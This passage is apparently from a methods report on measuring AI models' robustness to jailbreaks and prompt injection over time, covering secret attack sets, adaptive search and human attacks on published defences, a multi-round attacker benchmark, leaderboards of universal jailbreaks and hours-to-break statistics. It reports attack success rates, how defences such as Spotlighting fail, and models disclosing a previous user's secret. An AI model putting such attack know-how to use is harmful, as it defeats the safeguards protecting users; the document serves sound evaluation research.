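Dwork and colleagues propose another method, Thresholdout, which would suit a benchmark with a practice set and a secret set. The developer scores its model on the practice set, and the tester compares that score with the model's score on the secret set. If the two differ by no more than a threshold, the tester confirms only that they agree. Otherwise, the tester returns the secret-set score with random noise added. A developer that hasn't overfitted to the practice set learns almost nothing about the secret set, so the tester can answer a very large number of its queries.

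AILuminate limits feedback more simply, by not running tests on demand and by reporting results in five broad grades. Such limits will matter more for the jailbreak benchmark if MLCommons offers it as a service, as planned. Limiting feedback does not help if the prompts have leaked.

### How long a benchmark lasts

McGregor and colleagues rated 26 AI benchmarks for longevity for a project called BenchRisk. On their scale, 0 means a benchmark's creators have done nothing about the known risks, and 100 means they have dealt with all of them. AILuminate scored 75 and ARC-AGI-Private, a secret set of abstract puzzles, scored 52. None of the other 24 scored above 28, and six scored 0.

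These scores are expert judgments about precautions rather than measured lifespans. For example, the BenchRisk team gave a severity of 0.8 to the risk that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like. They estimated that refusing to test on demand makes this 70% less likely, so a benchmark that refuses gets 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56 points, before the team converts the total to its 100-point scale. Secret benchmarks score well largely because the method gives points for secrecy. At least one member of the team had also worked on AILuminate.

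McGregor and colleagues compared their scores with what happened to seven benchmarks after release. Models improved least on ARC-AGI-Private, between 2019 and mid-2024, but the team considers seven benchmarks far too few to draw a conclusion. The ARC puzzles may also have lasted because they were hard, whether or not they were secret.

A secret attack set's age probably matters less than how testers use it. If they run it only on downloaded models, on their own computers, it could stay secret for a long time. If they run it once on a hosted model, that first score is still valid, but the developer may have seen the prompts by its next release. Developers that have taken the test before can then have an advantage over those that have not, so testers should record who received which prompts and when.

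### Replacing the prompts

AILuminate has reserve prompts that MLCommons can move into the official set or use to check for overfitting. If a model does worse on new prompts than on old ones of equal difficulty, it has probably adapted to the old ones. With 1,200 prompts of each kind and an unsafe rate near 10%, the difference would have to exceed about 2.4 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. Each check uses up part of the reserve, because testing a hosted model gives its developer the new prompts.

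In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) generate new attack prompts automatically. They start with 200 goals from HarmBench and produce a large pool of prompts using existing attack methods and four small open models. They then try the prompts on all four models and keep the 500 that succeed against the most models. On ten other models, this set had an average ASR of 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts chosen at random from the pool. Testers can repeat the procedure whenever they need a new set.

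To see whether a replacement set would give similar results, the team built a second one that shared no prompts with the first. The ten models ranked in nearly the same order on both sets, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.822, where 1 means identical rankings. Four of the 45 pairs of models switched order. Since 13 of the pairs had overlapping margins of error on the first set, these reversals may be due to chance.

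A stable ranking doesn't make the scores interchangeable, because the second set could be harder for every model. Someone still has to run at least one model on both sets to compare their difficulty. The difficulty may also drift, because the procedure selects prompts that defeat the four small models. A tester who replaces those models with more robust ones each year will probably get progressively harder sets.

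New prompts also don't help if a model has already learned the goals or the attack methods. Testers can partly avoid this problem by collecting attacks only after the newest model in the comparison is released, so that no model has trained on those exact prompts, though it may have trained on similar ones. This can introduce a bias in the other direction, because people usually try their attacks on current models. Attacks collected after a release may therefore work best on the newer model and make it look weaker than its predecessor.

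Prize competitions for breaking models can supply attacks that no paper describes, and organisers who keep the successful entries secret have a held-out attack set. But entrants keep the attacks that worked on the contest's models, so those models will tend to look worse on the set than models that did not take part. The new attacks are also secret from developers only if the contest runs on computers that the developers don't control.

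### Can anyone dispute a secret score?

A developer that thinks its score is wrong can't inspect a secret suite, and other researchers can't rerun it. This is a serious drawback because published details often expose mistakes. Readers can spot the duplicated column in the HarmBench experiment by Xu and colleagues because the team printed its results for each attack. Because MLCommons published its judge's error rates, readers can tell that those rates don't fit the benchmark as a whole. But outsiders could not have discovered that a model on the test panel had also helped write one of the secret attacks, so MLCommons had to find and disclose this itself.

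Its main answer to the objection is controlled access, which Maple and colleagues say lets authorised auditors and researchers see the complete evidence for each system. So far, a member organisation has reviewed the attack code. That is useful, but a review by someone outside the consortium would carry more weight, especially if the developer in dispute helped choose the reviewer. Many disputes would not require a rerun, since a reviewer could judge the stored replies again.

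Testers can also publish a set after they retire it. Anyone could then check the old results, but attackers would get prompts that may still work, particularly on open-weight models, because developers can't patch copies that people have already downloaded. Testers could also no longer rely on the set to compare new models with earlier ones, because the new models may have trained on it.

A compromise would be to publish a random sample of the prompts and keep the rest secret. Prompts that share a goal or a template should be either all published or all secret, or the published ones will help developers prepare for the secret ones. Whether or not the prompts are published, buyers need to know that the old scores are out of date. Ghosh and colleagues require publishers to label results from retired versions of AILuminate as obsolete.

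Publishing a hash, or file fingerprint, before the test addresses the narrower suspicion that the tester changed the suite after seeing the results. The tester puts the goals, prompts and judge settings into one file, adds a long random string and publishes the hash of the whole file. The random string stops outsiders from guessing the contents and checking their guesses against the hash.

A matching hash doesn't show that the prompts were any good or that no developer had seen them. A dishonest tester could also publish hashes for ten suites and later reveal only the one with the most convenient results. To rule this out, the tester has to announce before the test which hash belongs to which version of the benchmark.

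## How can adaptive attacks be run so that their results can be compared?

A secret attack set still consists of fixed prompts, whereas a capable attacker keeps revising a prompt until it works. Testers can imitate that attacker, but then each system faces different attacks, which makes the scores hard to compare. Researchers had this problem years before chatbots, while trying to protect image classifiers, which assign labels such as "cat" to pictures.

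An attacker can make a classifier choose the wrong label by changing an image's pixels very slightly. *The Attacker Moves Second* recounts that researchers published defences against this at leading conferences, and others regularly broke them with variants of simple, known attacks. Two projects from 2020 made results easier to compare. AutoAttack is a standard set of four automated attacks that testers can run without tuning it to each defence. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack. It also accepts results from tailored attacks, and if one of these lowers a defence's score further, the leaderboard shows the lower score.

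This arrangement suited images because the problem was narrow. The attacker could change each pixel only by a set amount, and any wrong label counted as a success, so testers didn't need a judge to decide whether an attack had worked. Algorithms that used little compute also found attacks better than people did. Automated attacks on language models are slower and less reliable, and skilled people often do better. One well-known optimisation-based attack runs for 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries.

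### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* came out in October 2025 and appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Its team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences using gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. The attack success rate was above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

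Two of the defences guard against prompt injection by making the user's request stand out. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The team measured attack success rates as low as 1% for static attacks against these defences, but its search attack raised the rate above 95% for both. The rates also depend on the model being defended. With GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never worked, and the search attack succeeded 47% of the time against Spotlighting and 69% against Prompt Sandwiching.

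Three other defences, which trained a model on known attacks, did no better. The team's attacks on two of them, Circuit Breakers and StruQ, worked every time. The third, MetaSecAlign, had a reported ASR of 2% on a static benchmark, but the search attack reached 96%. Training on known attacks can therefore produce a very low ASR on a static benchmark and still give almost no protection from an attacker who adapts.

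The team also ran a contest with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people collectively beat all 40 challenges. In the 29 scenarios also used to test the search attack, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. Part of this gap exists because many people could try each scenario but the search ran only once. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search attack.

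### Why these results do not rank the defences

The team warns that its figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses", because it followed each original paper's benchmark and procedure. The attacks also make comparison harder, because the team picked the one it expected to work best against each defence, and no defence faced all four kinds. If one defence has an attack success rate of 71% and another 95%, the first may be stronger, or the attack on it may have been a worse fit. The team didn't need comparable scores, because its aim was to find out whether anyone could break each defence at all.

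Static attacks give every system the same prompts, which makes the comparison fairer, but the scores understate what a determined attacker could do. Without any added defence, static attacks succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5 Mini and 30% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time against GPT-5 Mini and 100% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5 Mini did better in both tests, but it would have seemed immune if only the static attacks had been run.

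### Fixing the attacker instead of the prompts

A tester can get some of the advantages of both adaptive attacks and fixed prompts by letting the prompts vary from system to system but keeping the attacker the same. This means stating in advance how much of the target the attacker can see, what it knows about the defence, which models and software it uses, how many attempts it gets and when a run ends.

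The 21-scenario benchmark that Jain and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 comes close to such a protocol. In each run, an attacking model gets up to 15 rounds against a defending model. The attacker sees the defender's earlier replies and feedback from the scorer, while the defender starts each round without memory of earlier rounds. The run ends at the attacker's first success. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested in all nine attacker-defender pairings, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 runs.

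The attackers succeeded in 11.4% of the runs. Further experiments by Jain and colleagues, and one in *The Attacker Moves Second* on a defence called MELON, show how much a single condition can change the result.

| What changed | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker learned how MELON works | 76% | 95% |
| The attacker could see its own earlier attempts and the replies | 0% | 36.1% |
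| The defender could remember earlier rounds | 57.4% | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-5.4 as the attacker | 5.4% | 16.8% |
| The attacker got 15 rounds instead of one | 0.3% | 11.4% |

The second row compares attackers that had the same 15 attempts, so the successes came from learning and not just from repeated tries. The fourth row shows that the attacker mattered at least as much as the defender. The weakest and strongest attackers differed by a factor of three, while the three defenders' ASRs ranged from 7.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 16.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a factor of about two.

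The scenarios also have to stay the same, because each model had its own weak spots. In a larger follow-up, Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed a previous user's secret in 30 of 60 runs, compared with six for GPT-5.4 and three for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In another scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted forged review scores for a conference paper in 26 of 60 runs, while GPT-5.4 did so once and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Adding more scenarios of either kind could change the order of the models.

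The rule for ending a run is easy to overlook, but it can affect the ASR. Jain and colleagues' conference abstract gives the three defenders' ASRs as 8.3%, 11.1% and 19.0%, while the full paper gives 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%. The abstract's rates correspond to 121 successes and the paper's to 108. The difference matches the 13 runs that ended early on an event that the paper's final success check does not count as a success. Nobody can know whether the attacker would have succeeded in the remaining rounds of those runs, so the overall ASR is between 11.4% and 12.8%.

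The choice of success check had a larger effect. With a broader check, which also counts protected text that a model quotes while refusing, there were 152 successes. Claude Opus 4.6 was then at 15.2% and GPT-5.4 at 10.8%, reversing their order.

### Reporting success as a curve

If testers record when each success happened, they can report a curve instead of a score at a single budget:

S(b) = (runs in which the attacker succeeded within budget b) / (all runs)

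The data from Jain and colleagues give this curve for each defender:

| Rounds | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Researchers can calculate the earlier points without running more attacks, by cutting the saved runs short. If one model's curve is lower than another's throughout, that model did better at every budget tested. If the curves cross, which model did better depends on the budget. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 swap places between rounds 10 and 15, although the difference between them is well within the noise. The combined curve was still rising at round 15, so the final figures are not upper limits.

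Using only the early rounds of a long run may understate what an attacker with a small budget could do, because an attacker that knows it has only three rounds might attack more directly than one that expects 15.

Curves also show improvements that a single score misses. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The search attack succeeded 100% of the time against the original model and 96% against MetaSecAlign, but the median number of queries before the first success rose from 14 to 37. The training slowed the attacker down, which could matter if the developer limits attempts or watches for repeated attacks.

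The median number of queries can mislead on its own because it leaves out the scenarios in which the attack failed. For GPT-5 Mini, adding Prompt Sandwiching lowered the ASR from 75% to 69%, but it also lowered the median from 58 queries to 38. The defence may have stopped some of the slower attacks, so that mostly quick successes remained. A curve over all scenarios keeps the failures in the denominator.

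Testers should also report how the attacker used its query budget. The search attack usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, and results varied greatly between runs. Eight searches of 100 queries each might therefore succeed more often than one search of 800.

### The same methods against two versions of Gemini

Google's tests of its Gemini models show how much rerunning an attack can differ from replaying it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of automated attackers that Google runs against successive versions of Gemini. The attackers try to make the model send a user's private data, such as a passport number, to a stranger. Some see only the model's output, while others also see the probability the model assigns to a given output. Each attacker develops its injections on one set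 of invented conversations, and the researchers measure the attack success rate (ASR) on conversations the attacker has not seen.

The researchers first tested Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing injections built against Gemini 2.0. They then reran three attack methods, letting each adapt to Gemini 2.5, in an email scenario and a calendar scenario. The table gives the strongest method's result in each scenario.

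| | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of injections built against Gemini 2.0 | 92% | 18% |
| Attack adapted to each model, email | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Attack adapted to each model, calendar | 100% | 94.6% |

The replay suggests a huge improvement, while the adapted attacks suggest a large one for email and hardly any for the calendar. The scenarios differ between rows, since the replay involved other tools and more kinds of private data, but Shi and colleagues say that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped at the replay. Google had trained Gemini 2.5 on injections derived from the same attack methods. That training included the email tool but not the calendar, which may explain why the model did better on email.

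The mean ASR across the three methods and two scenarios fell by about 47 percentage points, but this was mostly because one method almost stopped working, and a capable attacker would use one of the other two.

Shi and colleagues report how many queries each attacker needed to find its best injection, but they did not hold that number constant. In the calendar scenario, the strongest method used 4,320 queries on Gemini 2.0 and 2,160 on Gemini 2.5. Plotting attack success against the number of queries for each model would show whether Gemini 2.5 was harder to attack with the same number of queries.

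Adapting to a defence doesn't always help the attacker. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences on Gemini 2.0 against the three attack methods. In eight of the 24 cases, the adapted attack did worse than the one built against the undefended model. They suspect that some defences gave the attacker misleading feedback without making the model much safer. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack and count whichever result is worse for the defender, as RobustBench does.

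### When the attackers are people

The same approach can work with human attackers if testers treat a whole session of attempts as one trial. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,000 attacks through an online game in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. Players see the model's answer after each attempt and can adjust their next attempt. The main measure is the attacker failure rate, the share of sessions in which the player never succeeds.

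To catch overblocking, Pfister and colleagues also measure how often ordinary users complete a session without being blocked. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, the PIGuard filter lowered the search attack's ASR against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 100% to 71%, but it also lowered the share of ordinary tasks the system completed from 74% to 39%.

The game fixes the task and the feedback, but not who takes part or how much effort they make. The contest in *The Attacker Moves Second* shows how much these differences can distort a score. One challenge compared six models with and without PromptGuard, a filter meant to detect prompt injections. For five of the six, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the filter on. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%.

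A filter for suspicious text should not make attacks easier, so the rise in the success rate probably came from how participants behaved. A prize for the shortest successful prompt encouraged them to keep submitting variations on prompts that already worked, which would inflate the rate.

Human attackers also improve. Davies says in *State of Jailbreaks* that attacks become more sophisticated as defences get better. Some testers measure how long experts need to break a model. For some models, this time rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months.

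### What happens when the attacking model improves

A protocol that uses an AI attacker has the same problem, because its results change when the attacking model changes. A more capable attacker may find more weaknesses and make every defender look worse. Jain and colleagues note that their attackers sometimes refuse to attack, so a newer attacker with stricter safety training could instead make every defender look better.

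Testers can slow this drift by using an attacker model with open weights and keeping a copy. They also have to keep the software that writes the model's instructions and manages its memory. In a competition that Jain and colleagues ran, every team used the same open model, gpt-oss-20b, but the attack success rate still differed by 23.3 percentage points between the best and worst attacking software.

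A frozen attacker eventually falls behind real ones, so a long series needs new attackers as well. To separate their effect from that of the defending models, testers can run both attackers against both models and fill in the same kind of table as for old and new attack suites. The figures here are invented:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker | 30% | 2% |
| New attacker | 60% | 50% |

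A tester who always used the latest attacker would report a rise from 30% to 50%. With the attacker held constant, the new model is better by 28 points against the old attacker and by 10 points against the new one. Changing the attacker adds 30 points on the old model and 48 on the new one. The reported change of 20 points is the sum of a model effect and an attacker effect, and there are two ways to split it:

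50 − 30 = (2 − 30) + (50 − 2) = −28 + 48

50 − 30 = (50 − 60) + (60 − 30) = −10 + 30

The two splits differ because the new model stops the old attacker almost completely but not the new one. Testers should therefore report all four cells, one for each pairing of model and attacker. For a claim about current risk, the 10-point improvement against the new attacker matters more, because real attackers can use the new tools. Testers also need enough runs, since with 100 independent runs per cell, the 18-point difference between the two improvements has a margin of error of about 17 points.

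Jain and colleagues' nine pairings have the right layout for comparing successive versions of one attacker, but their attackers come from three different developers, so the results can't show how such versions would differ.

Replaying the old attacker's saved prompts takes fewer resources than running the attacker again, but it only tests whether those prompts still work, not whether the attacker could find new ones that do. Jain and colleagues took the prompts from 62 successful runs and replayed them three times on each of the three defenders. The prompts worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had originally defeated and in 12% of trials on the other two.

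The drop from 67% to 12% mainly shows that the attacks were specific to their original targets. It isn't evidence of progress, because none of these models is a successor to another. Success also depended on the direction of transfer. Prompts that had defeated GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 72% of trials, but prompts that had defeated Gemini 2.5 Pro worked on GPT-5.4 in only 5%. Part of the drop from 92% to 18% between the two Gemini versions could also be due to attacks being specific to their original target. A tester who replays previously successful attacks on a new model should at least replay them on the old one too, because even there the success rate may be well below 100%.

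### How FAR.AI runs and dates its leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched its AI Security Leaderboard in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* that version 1.0 of its standard excludes adaptive attacks, mainly because of their cost. Instead, the leaderboard uses a fixed recipe for making attacks, with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources, that allow more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced attacker assembled without tailoring them to any model.

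The goals cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The team calls a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 goals in a domain. To save money, the team first tries each combination on eight goals per domain. If a combination succeeds at least half the time, the team tests it on 24 other goals. It uses the full set only for combinations that also pass this second test.

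| Model | Week of testing | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 13 July | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29 June | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 13 July | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 July | 0 | 0 |

All the tests took place within three weeks, so changes in the available attacks are unlikely to have affected the ranking much. The settings differed slightly. For example, most models in the earlier round had a lower limit on reply length, but Timm and colleagues found possible truncation in fewer than 0.1% of cases.

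The team also tested some earlier models. In biology, the expert combinations had produced ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, while Grok 4.5 had none. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had as many as Grok 4.3 or more. The leaderboard can't show a trend for Anthropic and OpenAI, because their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had already scored zero. A score of zero also doesn't mean that no universal jailbreak exists. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, which would be 300,000 out of 100 million. Timm and colleagues also note that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, which this test can't distinguish from one another.

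FAR.AI plans to add major new models as they appear and to revise the standard as attacks and defences change. When it adds adaptive attacks, some of the July 2026 models could serve as anchors, if their developers still offer them. Even results from a repeat of version 1.0 would need careful interpretation, because FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication. The next models may do better because their developers fixed the particular weaknesses in that report.

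FAR.AI deliberately held back some attacks, according to its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and these could help check whether an improvement is more general. FAR.AI can also use the recipe to draw 1,000 new random combinations for each test. These would be about as difficult on average as the first 1,000, but they could not show whether a model had been trained on the 67 building blocks.

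## Can the effort an attacker needs serve as the measure?

The fixed recipe that Timm and colleagues used could not distinguish between the models that scored zero, and scores from a revised recipe won't be on the same scale. An alternative is to decide in advance what counts as breaking a system and measure the effort it takes. The tester lets skilled attackers use any method they like and reports how many hours or how much money they needed. The unit stays the same when attackers change techniques, so in principle one can compare two hours in 2024 with ten hours in 2026. That works only if the definition of a break stays the same and an hour of attacking achieves as much at both dates.

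### From ten minutes to over seven hours

The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that attacks leading systems in cooperation with their developers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier system and over seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

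The expert had to find one attack that made the system comply with a high proportion of harmful requests it had been trained to refuse. AISI doesn't put a number on "high", and it warns that compliance alone doesn't show whether the answers were accurate or a novice could use them. For its other timings, it describes a stricter criterion, under which the jailbroken system must give forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards.

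Those other timings vary widely. Davies, who leads the AISI team that carries out the attacks, gave rough figures in a talk:

| What differed | Slower to break | Faster to break |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of misuse, same model | About 5 hours (biological) | About 10 minutes (other kinds) |
| Developer, recent models | About 5 hours | About 30 minutes |

The effort needed thus differs 30-fold between kinds of misuse on one model, nearly as much as the 40-fold rise over six months. Developers have concentrated their extra safeguards on biology. AISI found that even within one kind of misuse, systems sometimes answered harmful requests without a jailbreak. Attackers also broke open-weight systems very quickly. Anyone who has the model's files can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters around it.

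### How much the 40-fold rise can support

The comparison covers two systems, which AISI doesn't name, in one of the best-defended domains, so it can't show a trend for AI models in general. AISI says progress can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems and kinds of misuse one measures.

The two times also measure different kinds of work. The attack on the earlier system used a publicly known weakness, so the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering it. The attack on the later system required a new jailbreak. If an expert would have needed two hours to find a new weakness in the earlier system, the like-for-like rise would be about 3.5-fold. But 10 minutes was the relevant figure for an attacker at the time, who could also have used the public weakness.

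The "40" is not a precise estimate, because AISI gives only one time per system and luck may also have played a part. Suppose that a tester is equally likely to find a break in any minute of searching. For two equally robust systems, the probability that the second search takes more than x times as long as the first is then 1/(1 + x), which falls to 2.5% only when x is 39. An observed ratio of 42 would give a 95% interval for the true ratio from about 1.1 to 1,600. The assumption fits poorly here, since applying a known attack is hardly a random search, and a team that has attacked many systems can probably recognise a much harder one.

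Improvement in the testers' skill has the opposite effect. If AISI's experts got better during those six months, the later system would have taken them even longer with their earlier skills.

Despite all this, the comparison supports the claim that at least one developer had built safeguards that increased the time an expert attacker needed from a few minutes to most of a working day. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. The comparison doesn't show that the later system was 40 times safer, and AISI still found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

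### Six hours in 2026

The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step tasks for agents. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports that getting hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot took about six hours, and is probably describing the same test.

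This figure cannot be soundly compared with either the earlier seven hours or the 10 minutes that Davies gave, because the seven hours were for biology and the 10 minutes were for a mixture of harms outside biology on a different model. The first comparison would suggest a slight decline and the second a 36-fold improvement.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes several rounds in which AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI then improved the safeguards. AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. OpenAI doesn't say how long AISI took in each round, which would have shown whether the fixes were making the next jailbreak harder to find.

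OpenAI's automated search illustrates why such times would be informative. With the safeguards active, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark under the best universal jailbreak the search found. After OpenAI added mitigations, the model solved none under the same jailbreak. The 0% score reflects only the fix's effect on that one attack, and AISI expected further testing to find jailbreaks similar to those it had reported.

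Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that four private testing organisations had found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required an attack to unlock prohibited behaviour without badly damaging the model's abilities. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI does not state with it how many hours of testing it reflects. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws). OpenAI says it has mitigated these jailbreaks, but does not say whether they would have met the criteria for the outside testers.

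### When the search finds nothing

An unsuccessful search still contains information, provided the tester reports how long it lasted. Suppose five testers each get up to 40 hours. One breaks the system after 10 hours, another after 20, and the other three find nothing. Averaging the two successful searches gives 15 hours, which ignores 120 hours of failed work. The better estimate divides all the time spent by the number of breaks:

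m = T / r = (10 + 20 + 40 + 40 + 40) / 2 = 75 hours

Here T is the total tester-hours, r is the number of breaks, and m is the estimated mean time to a break. The estimate assumes that each further hour has the same chance of producing a break.

The estimate is rough because it is based on only two breaks. When two events are observed, the standard method for counts of rare events gives a 95% interval of 0.242 to 7.22 for the expected count. Dividing 150 hours by those limits gives a 95% interval of about 21 to 620 hours per break.

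If attackers find no breaks in T hours, one can calculate only a lower limit on m, the mean time to find a break. The probability of finding nothing in that time is exp(−T/m). Setting this to 5% gives a lower limit of m = T / ln 20, or about a third of the time spent.

| Breaks in 150 tester-hours | Estimated hours per break | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | At least 50 |
| 1 | 150 | 27 to 5,900 |
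| 2 | 75 | 21 to 620 |
| 5 | 30 | 13 to 92 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 to 31 |

A developer whose testers find nothing in 20 hours can therefore rule out only mean times below about seven hours. For GPT-6 Astra, 400 hours of failed searching would imply a mean of at least about 130 hours, and 4,000 hours would imply at least 1,300. Readers can't tell which of these bounds is closer to the right one unless they know how long the testers searched.

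The assumption of a constant rate is often false. Testers usually try known attacks first, so breaks may be most likely in the first few minutes. Later, the rate may rise as testers learn how the system reacts. If every break of a system takes seven hours of continuous work, 150 people who try for one hour each will find nothing, and the formula will wrongly put the mean at 50 hours or more. Testers should publish the length and outcome of each search as well as the total. They should also say who shared notes, because five people who pursue the same idea provide less evidence than five who work separately.

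### Dollars instead of hours

Timm and colleagues measure effort in money. They estimate what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by trying random combinations of known techniques. The average was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those models they give a statistical lower limit, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts at more than $14,000. This limit reflects how much they searched, which a count of zero would not.

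However, the ratio between two models depends on the attacker. Grok had 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks as Gemini among the random combinations, but only 1.7 times as many among those that an expert assembled.

The dollar cost of an attack can also change for reasons unrelated to safeguards. If the attacker's main expense is the fee for querying the model, a developer that halves its prices will cut the cost of an attack almost in half, which will make the model look less robust. Comparisons over time would need to hold prices fixed or report the number of queries alongside the cost.

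A judge that overlooks successful attacks makes a model look harder to break than it is. In a check against human labels, the automated judge that Timm and colleagues used missed 33% of the successful attacks in biology. If it missed a third of every attack's successes, even an attack that worked on every goal would score about 67%, below the 75% needed to qualify as universal. The misses can't be that evenly spread, because ten combinations did qualify in biology against Grok 4.3.

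Bounties, the rewards that developers offer for reporting a jailbreak, are a poor guide to the market price of the effort an attacker needs. If 50 people each spend 20 hours on a $20,000 bounty and one of them wins, the group earns an average of $20 an hour for its 1,000 hours of work, far below what experts charge. Many people enter for reputation or fun. A developer can also double a bounty without changing its safeguards, because its budget has grown or a launch is approaching. An unclaimed bounty might mean that the system is robust, that few people tried, or that someone found a jailbreak and didn't report it.

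### What an hour of attacking buys

Testers get more done in an hour as they learn. OpenAI says it uses the same outside organisations for many launches, and that they build up knowledge of its policies, its safeguards and how to attack them. Suppose testers become twice as productive between two releases, and the time to a break rises from 10 hours to 15. At their old skill, the new system would have taken them 30 hours to break, so by that measure its safeguards have improved threefold. But an attacker as skilled as the testers are now needs only 15 hours, so the unadjusted figure is the better guide to current exposure.

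The access testers get can change just as much. AISI's testers of GPT-5.6 could read the reasoning of the model that monitors for misuse, see the exact wording of the policies it enforced, and learn at once which attempts the filters had flagged. In earlier biosecurity tests, OpenAI also gave AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and switched off some protections so testers could probe the others separately. Outsiders have none of this access and would presumably need longer to break the safeguards. OpenAI calls the access it gave private testers for GPT-5.6 unprecedented, so if they broke GPT-5.6 faster than GPT-5.5, the reason might be the access rather than weaker safeguards.

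Automation makes expert hours harder to interpret. When one system refused a request, AISI's testers used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, according to The Star. An expert who spends an hour setting up such a search and leaves it running overnight could report one hour of effort or twelve. Testers should report both human time and machine time.

Computing time is not a constant unit either. OpenAI reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) of automated attacks on GPT-5.6 and 200,000 on GPT-6 Astra. The lower figure covers only one part of the testing and leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. OpenAI adds that its newer attackers accomplish more per GPU-hour. Both figures are totals for a whole campaign, so they don't show how much computing a single successful attack required.

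Once someone publishes a jailbreak, the time everyone else needs to break the system can drop from hours to minutes, as it had for the earlier system in AISI's comparison. Even a break that took many hours to find can then do widespread harm. If a system takes 75 hours to break on average and 100 people each try for 10 hours, the constant-rate formula predicts about 13 breaks, and only one person has to share the method. How quickly the developer finds and fixes published attacks therefore matters as well as the time to a first break.

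### Testing both systems with the same people

The best way to control for these changes is to have the same testers attack the old and new systems during the same period, with equal access, tools and time limits. The comparison then doesn't depend on how skilled testers were when the old system was released.

The order of the tests affects the measured effort, because people learn from the first system they attack. Suppose a tester new to both systems needs 10 hours for the old one or 20 for the new one, and experience with either halves the time needed for the other. Testing the old system first then gives 10 hours for each, while testing the new one first gives 20 hours for the new system and 5 for the old.

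| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who start with the old system | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Testers who start with the new system | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| Average | 7.5 hours | 15 hours |

The new system would seem no better if everyone started with the old one, and four times as hard to break if everyone started with the new one. If half the testers start with each system, the averages show the true twofold difference. The testers should be split at random, since the most skilled might otherwise choose to start with the newer system.

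This works less well if practice on one system helps with the other more than the reverse, for example because a method that breaks the new system also breaks the old one immediately, but not the other way around. The tester can then limit the comparison to each person's first search, which still gives 10 hours against 20 but uses half the data. The old system also has to be available with its original safeguards, which usually requires the developer's help.

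The old system may still fall in minutes to an attack published after its release. That result fairly reflects how exposed the system is today, but not how well its developer had protected it at launch. Evaluators can separate the two by recording whether each break used a published technique.

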